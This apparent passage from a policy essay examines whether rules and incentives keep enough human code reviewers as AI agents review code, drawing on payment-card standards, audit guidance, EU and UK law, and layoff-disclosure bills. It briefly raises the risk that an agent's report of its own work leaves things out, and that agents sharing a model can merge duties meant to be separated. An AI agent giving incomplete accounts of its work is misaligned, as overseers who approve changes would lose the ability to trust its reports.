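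AI can now take over the first reading of most code changes, including the search for common bugs, and deal with the warnings from automatic code checkers. According to *Fragments*, the software consultant Birgitta Böckeler found these checkers more useful with agents than with people, because agents can address every warning and people tend to ignore some. A person may not need to read the code at all when a complete specification exists, as it does for a proof or a faithful rewrite.

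People still have to decide what the software should do and supply the rules nobody has written down. These tasks mostly fall under the deciding and delivering that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to remain human work. Someone also has to judge whether an agent's account of its work leaves anything out. Better models will help with all of this only if someone gives them the missing information.

The final approval of an ordinary change falls between these groups. Suppose 9% of the changes an AI approves are wrong, and a $100 human review would catch half of those. The review pays for itself if the average fault costs more than about $2,200 ($100 ÷ 0.045). If a better AI reduced the 9% to 2%, the average fault would have to cost more than $10,000. So as AI reviewers improve, people should read fewer changes and concentrate on those that could do the most damage. The number of lines is a poor guide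 to potential damage, because a three-line change to the login page can do more harm than 3,000 lines that redesign the help pages.

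## What can keep enough reviewers in place?

Even if AI reads most of a company's code, people still need to review the changes that could do the most damage. A manager who can save $1 million a year by cutting the team from 20 engineers to 16 may not keep enough reviewers without outside pressure or a different pay package. Several existing rules call for a review, an approval or a second person, but a company can satisfy most of them with just a signature, and some without any human reviewer.

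### Payment-card rules

An online shop that accepts cards must follow the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, which card companies and banks enforce through their contracts. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Service Providers r2* (2025) sets out the requirements for companies that handle card data for others. These companies must review custom software before release to find and correct security weaknesses. Another requirement seems to protect human reviewers, because changes must be "reviewed by individuals other than the originating code author" who know about secure coding, and management must approve the result.

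But the standard requires a second person to read the code only "if manual code reviews are performed". A note allows companies to review code "using either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both", so a company can switch entirely to an automated reviewer and still meet the standard. Someone with authority must still approve each change, but they don't have to read it first.

The standard also makes an exception for companies with few staff. Companies normally have to separate the people who develop software from those who release it, but a small team can let one developer do both from two accounts, with extra controls. A company that had just dismissed a fifth of its engineers might try to use this exception.

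The closest thing to a staffing rule is in the standard's guidance, which WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reproduces. It describes review as tiring and most effective on small amounts of code, and it recommends monitoring reviewers' workload. This is good advice, but companies don't have to follow it.

### Audits of financial reporting

Auditors of companies listed in the US look for separation of duties, which means that no one person can both make a mistake (or commit a fraud) and hide it. Their regulator, the PCAOB, requires them under *AS 2110* to understand risks such as "unauthorized changes to systems or programs" and IT staff getting more access than their jobs require. The standard does not prescribe code review. It concerns systems that affect the accounts, so it might cover the shop's payment records but probably not its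 address page.

*Staff Views* (2009), by the regulator's staff, defines separation of duties as "dividing incompatible functions among different people". Smaller companies may use other controls, such as outside contractors or checks by a manager. Even if a company controls changes to its programs badly, an auditor can test the automated controls that depend on those programs and may conclude that they worked. A company could therefore pass its audit after losing most of its code reviewers.

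Newer guidance from COSO, a group of accounting and auditing bodies whose framework many companies use to design their controls, deals with AI directly. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends matching the amount of human checking to the risk and separating the people who configure an AI from those who approve its output. For changes to the AI systems themselves, it allows independent validation by either people or machines.

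COSO also has a test for whether a company is relying on an AI, and the test would be useful in code review. Suppose an AI matches accounting entries to documents. If a manager approves the matches after seeing only the AI's output, COSO counts this as relying on the AI, so the company needs evidence that the AI works. If the manager repeats the matching on all or a sample of the entries, COSO doesn't count this as reliance. By the same test, an engineer who approves a change after reading only the agent's report is relying on the agent.

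Splitting the work between two AI agents may not separate the duties. KPMG warns that agents can combine jobs that different people used to do, and that the risk is greater if the agents share a model.

### An AI reviewer under audit

Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, already uses AI review under rules of this kind. North (2026) explains in *Review is the bottleneck now* that the company operates under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used schemes for auditing security controls, and that AI is the only required reviewer for about 40% of its changes. More than a dozen specialized AI reviewers look for different problems, and an ordinary program turns their findings into a decision. A person always reviews changes to logins, encryption or the approval rules themselves.

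Rewind's system keeps an agent's change from going live until a person clicks a button and becomes accountable for it. The company treats this click as sufficient separation of duties. But the person doesn't have to read the code first, so the click doesn't guarantee that they checked it.

The early results are good but cover very little time. People agreed with the AI on about 99% of the changes both had reviewed, and none of the changes it approved had caused a failure. Rewind was merging about 40 changes a day and had used the system live for one week when North wrote about it. That suggests around 80 changes had no human reviewer, and zero failures in 80 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%. Also, many of the changes were routine version updates.

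North repeats another company's observation that all its past outages came from changes that people had approved. This would be true of any company where people approve all changes, however well they review them. North's stronger argument is that engineers can give risky changes more attention if AI handles the simple ones. But management decides whether they can, and it could use the time saved as a reason to cut the team.

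For one of its security checks, Anthropic lets teams approve their own projects if Claude rates the launch's risk as low enough.

### European and British law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But "high-risk" covers uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, not writing code in general. The overseer of a screening system checks its judgments about applicants, not the code behind it. The article requires a second person only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits.

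The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for most of the listed uses and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. An AI that helps a company decide which engineers to dismiss would probably count as high-risk, so the Act may eventually require more human oversight of that decision than of AI-written code.

The EU's new product liability directive applies to software put on the market after December 9, 2026. People who suffer injury, damage to property or loss of personal data because of a defect can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. A record of approvals is generally no defense, so the company benefits only from checking that reduces defects. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, and businesses cannot claim. It would cover an injury caused by an app that miscalculates an insulin dose,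 but probably not the loss when a shop sends a parcel to the wrong street.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers companies that sell software or connected devices, though not most websites. Since September 2026 these companies have had to report security holes that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027 they must also test and review security regularly. The largest fines will be €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law does not require a person to do the reviews.

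A large enough fine or compensation bill could change a company's decision to cut engineers. When customers bear half the cost of a $30 million failure, the company expects to gain $250,000 a year by cutting four engineers. A penalty of $5 million per failure would cancel that gain, because 5% of $5 million is $250,000. If only one failure in three led to a penalty, the penalty would have to be $15 million.

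British finance puts pressure on individuals instead. Banks, insurers and investment firms must name the senior managers responsible for each part of the business, and regulators can punish a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. TSB's chief information officer paid a personal fine under these rules for accepting a supplier's assurances too readily. The rules don't set a required number of reviewers, but an executive who cuts the team may later have to explain to a regulator how they checked whether the cut was safe. Pointing to a signature would not be a good answer. Most software companies outside finance face no similar rules.

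### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules requiring human oversight help. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on how governments should supervise algorithms, such as those that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, because they accept the algorithm's mistakes and override its correct predictions. Green also argues that the policies make things worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it, who then takes the blame for its mistakes.

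A rule that a human must approve every change could reassure customers and auditors while engineers approved AI-written code they had no time to read.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public could review both before the agency went ahead. A software company could apply the evidence requirement by testing whether its reviewers catch faults when they work at the speed it expects.

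Green's argument is less convincing for code than for court decisions, because a reviewer can run the code, while a judge cannot test whether a defendant will reoffend. People also seem to catch many bugs that AI reviewers miss. The argument is a good reason to distrust an approval rule on its own, but not to stop using human reviewers.

### What can a company do for itself?

The most useful step is probably to measure how well review works before cutting anyone. Disasters are too rare to learn from, but a company can find out fairly quickly how many ordinary faults its reviewers catch. It could plant 50 known faults in changes awaiting review and, before release, remove any that reviewers miss. If the full team catches 35 of them and a trial team of 16 catches 25 of another 50, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 25. The trial should include the busiest weeks of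 the year, and reviewers shouldn't know which changes contain the planted faults.

A company can also set a minimum review time and use it to work out how many engineers it needs. At 30 minutes per change, 100 changes a week take 3,000 minutes, so if each engineer reviews for 240 minutes a week, the company needs 13 engineers. A manager who wants fewer would have to reduce the number of changes or show that AI can safely review some of them. A minimum time doesn't guarantee attention, though, because a bored engineer can leave a change open on the screen for half an hour. For on-call work, Orosz's minimum of six engineers is a sensible rule of thumb, but no experiment supports that exact number.

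Some of the other common advice has more evidence behind it:

- **Count failures and rework next to savings.** The Indian textile trial is some evidence for this, but nobody seems to have run a similar one on software teams.
- **Require senior engineers to review the most important changes.** Wharton recommends this wherever AI-assisted changes affect revenue, legal compliance or customers. It is only advice, and Amazon denies having adopted the rule that seemed to put it into practice.
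- **Shrink through turnover instead of layoffs.** This gives people time to hand over their work, but the studies of departures at Avaya and on Google's Chrome team disagree about how much harm departures do.

When a company relies on turnover to cut staff, who leaves also depends on chance or on the employees' own choices. *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification* (Bellack, 2026) reports that Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 people, or 27% of its staff, in October 2026. Such an offer may appeal most to experienced engineers who can easily find another job. A company that relies on departures therefore needs to replace anyone whose exit leaves only one person who understands a part of the software.

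### How long should a bonus wait?

A company could also change what the manager stands to lose. Suppose the manager normally gets a bonus of $250,000 a year, and cutting four engineers adds the usual $50,000. The company holds each bonus back for n years and cancels it if a serious failure happens in the meantime. The yearly chance of a failure is 5% with 20 engineers and 10% with 16. On average, the manager can then expect

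$250,000 × 0.95ⁿ by keeping all 20, or $300,000 × 0.90ⁿ by cutting to 16.

| Years the company holds the bonus | Keep 20 engineers | Cut to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 | $214,000 | $219,000 |
| 4 | $204,000 | $197,000 |
| 7 | $175,000 | $143,000 |

After three years the cut still pays slightly better, but after four it doesn't. The exact turning point is about 3.4 years.

A good delay should stop bad cuts without stopping sound ones. With a five-year delay, the manager loses from any cut that raises the yearly risk by more than 3.4 percentage points. The company's own break-even point is 3.3, so the manager would make nearly the same choice as a well-informed owner. Both would still gain from a cut that added only 2 points.

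The delay works only because the manager could also lose the ordinary bonus. If the company held back just the extra $50,000, the manager would be choosing between nothing and a chance of $50,000, and no delay would be long enough. The company also has to keep holding the money after the manager leaves. British banks already have to hold back part of their senior managers' bonuses for several years, so the idea is practical.

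Deferring the manager's pay has drawbacks, though. The manager might hide failures or argue that they weren't serious, so someone else has to decide which failures count. The manager would also lose money over failures that had nothing to do with the cut. The case for deferred pay in software rests on theory and arithmetic rather than on evidence from companies that have tried it.

### Should software engineers need a license?

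An engineer who could lose a license might refuse to approve unsafe work, and a law requiring a licensed engineer's approval would make that refusal hard for a manager to ignore. Bellack argues for such licensing by comparing software engineers with architects. An American architect needs a degree, a six-part exam and often years of supervised experience before approving plans, which usually takes over a decade. Firms train junior architects even though they lose money on them at first.

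Architects learn to judge buildings without first working as builders. Bellack thinks software engineers could likewise learn to specify and review systems while AI does the coding. This would address the problem that companies are hiring fewer of the juniors who would become reviewers.

There are good reasons to doubt that licensing would work. A license shows that an engineer was competent when they passed the exam, but it doesn't give them 48 minutes to read a change. A company might also keep just one licensed engineer to sign everything. Licensing makes engineers scarcer and more expensive, which is hard to justify for software that can do little harm. AI tools also change so quickly that an exam may be out of date within months. Engineers have shown little interest in licensing in the past. The council that writes American engineering licensing exams introduced one in software in 2013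 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

A narrower rule might be worth trying for software that can kill people or expose millions of records. Congress has shown more interest in collecting data and supporting training. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, and those are their main priorities.

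### Would disclosing AI layoffs help?

*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that three US states now require companies to disclose AI's part in layoffs. California's governor signed its law on September 30, 2026. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that employers must disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. The law doesn't change the required 60 days' notice, the penalties, or the size of layoff that triggers the rules. A mass layoff in California generally means at least 50 people, so cutting four engineers would not count.

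Other proposals would require regular reports:

| Proposal | What employers would report | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | AI's effects on hiring and business practices, every year | Passed both houses in June 2026; sponsors were urging the governor to sign it in late August |
| New Jersey's Senate Bill 4458 | Job cuts due to AI, with rewards for retraining workers | Introduced by September 2026 |
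| The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, hiring, unfilled jobs and retraining, every quarter | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 and the House in June 2026 |

New York's bill would cover businesses with more than 50 employees, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describes the sponsors' appeal to Governor Kathy Hochul. Bergeron's *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill* (2026) reports on the New Jersey proposal.

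Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the federal bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), and it went to a committee the same day. The House version would cover major companies and federal agencies, according to Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026).

The federal bill would be the most useful for studying what happens to engineering teams. As the Workplace Privacy Report (2025) explains, companies would have to count the jobs they left unfilled largely because of AI, which the layoff trackers miss. But the companies' reports would classify jobs by industry, so they wouldn't show whether a bank had lost code reviewers or clerks.

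GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and a company that wanted to avoid attention could blame restructuring. Disclosure might still discourage AI-washing if false reports carried a penalty, but it would do little to keep reviewers in place, because a company could report a cut accurately and still make it. The 60-day notice period in existing law probably helps more, since it gives an engineer time to explain to a colleague how the warehouse system works.
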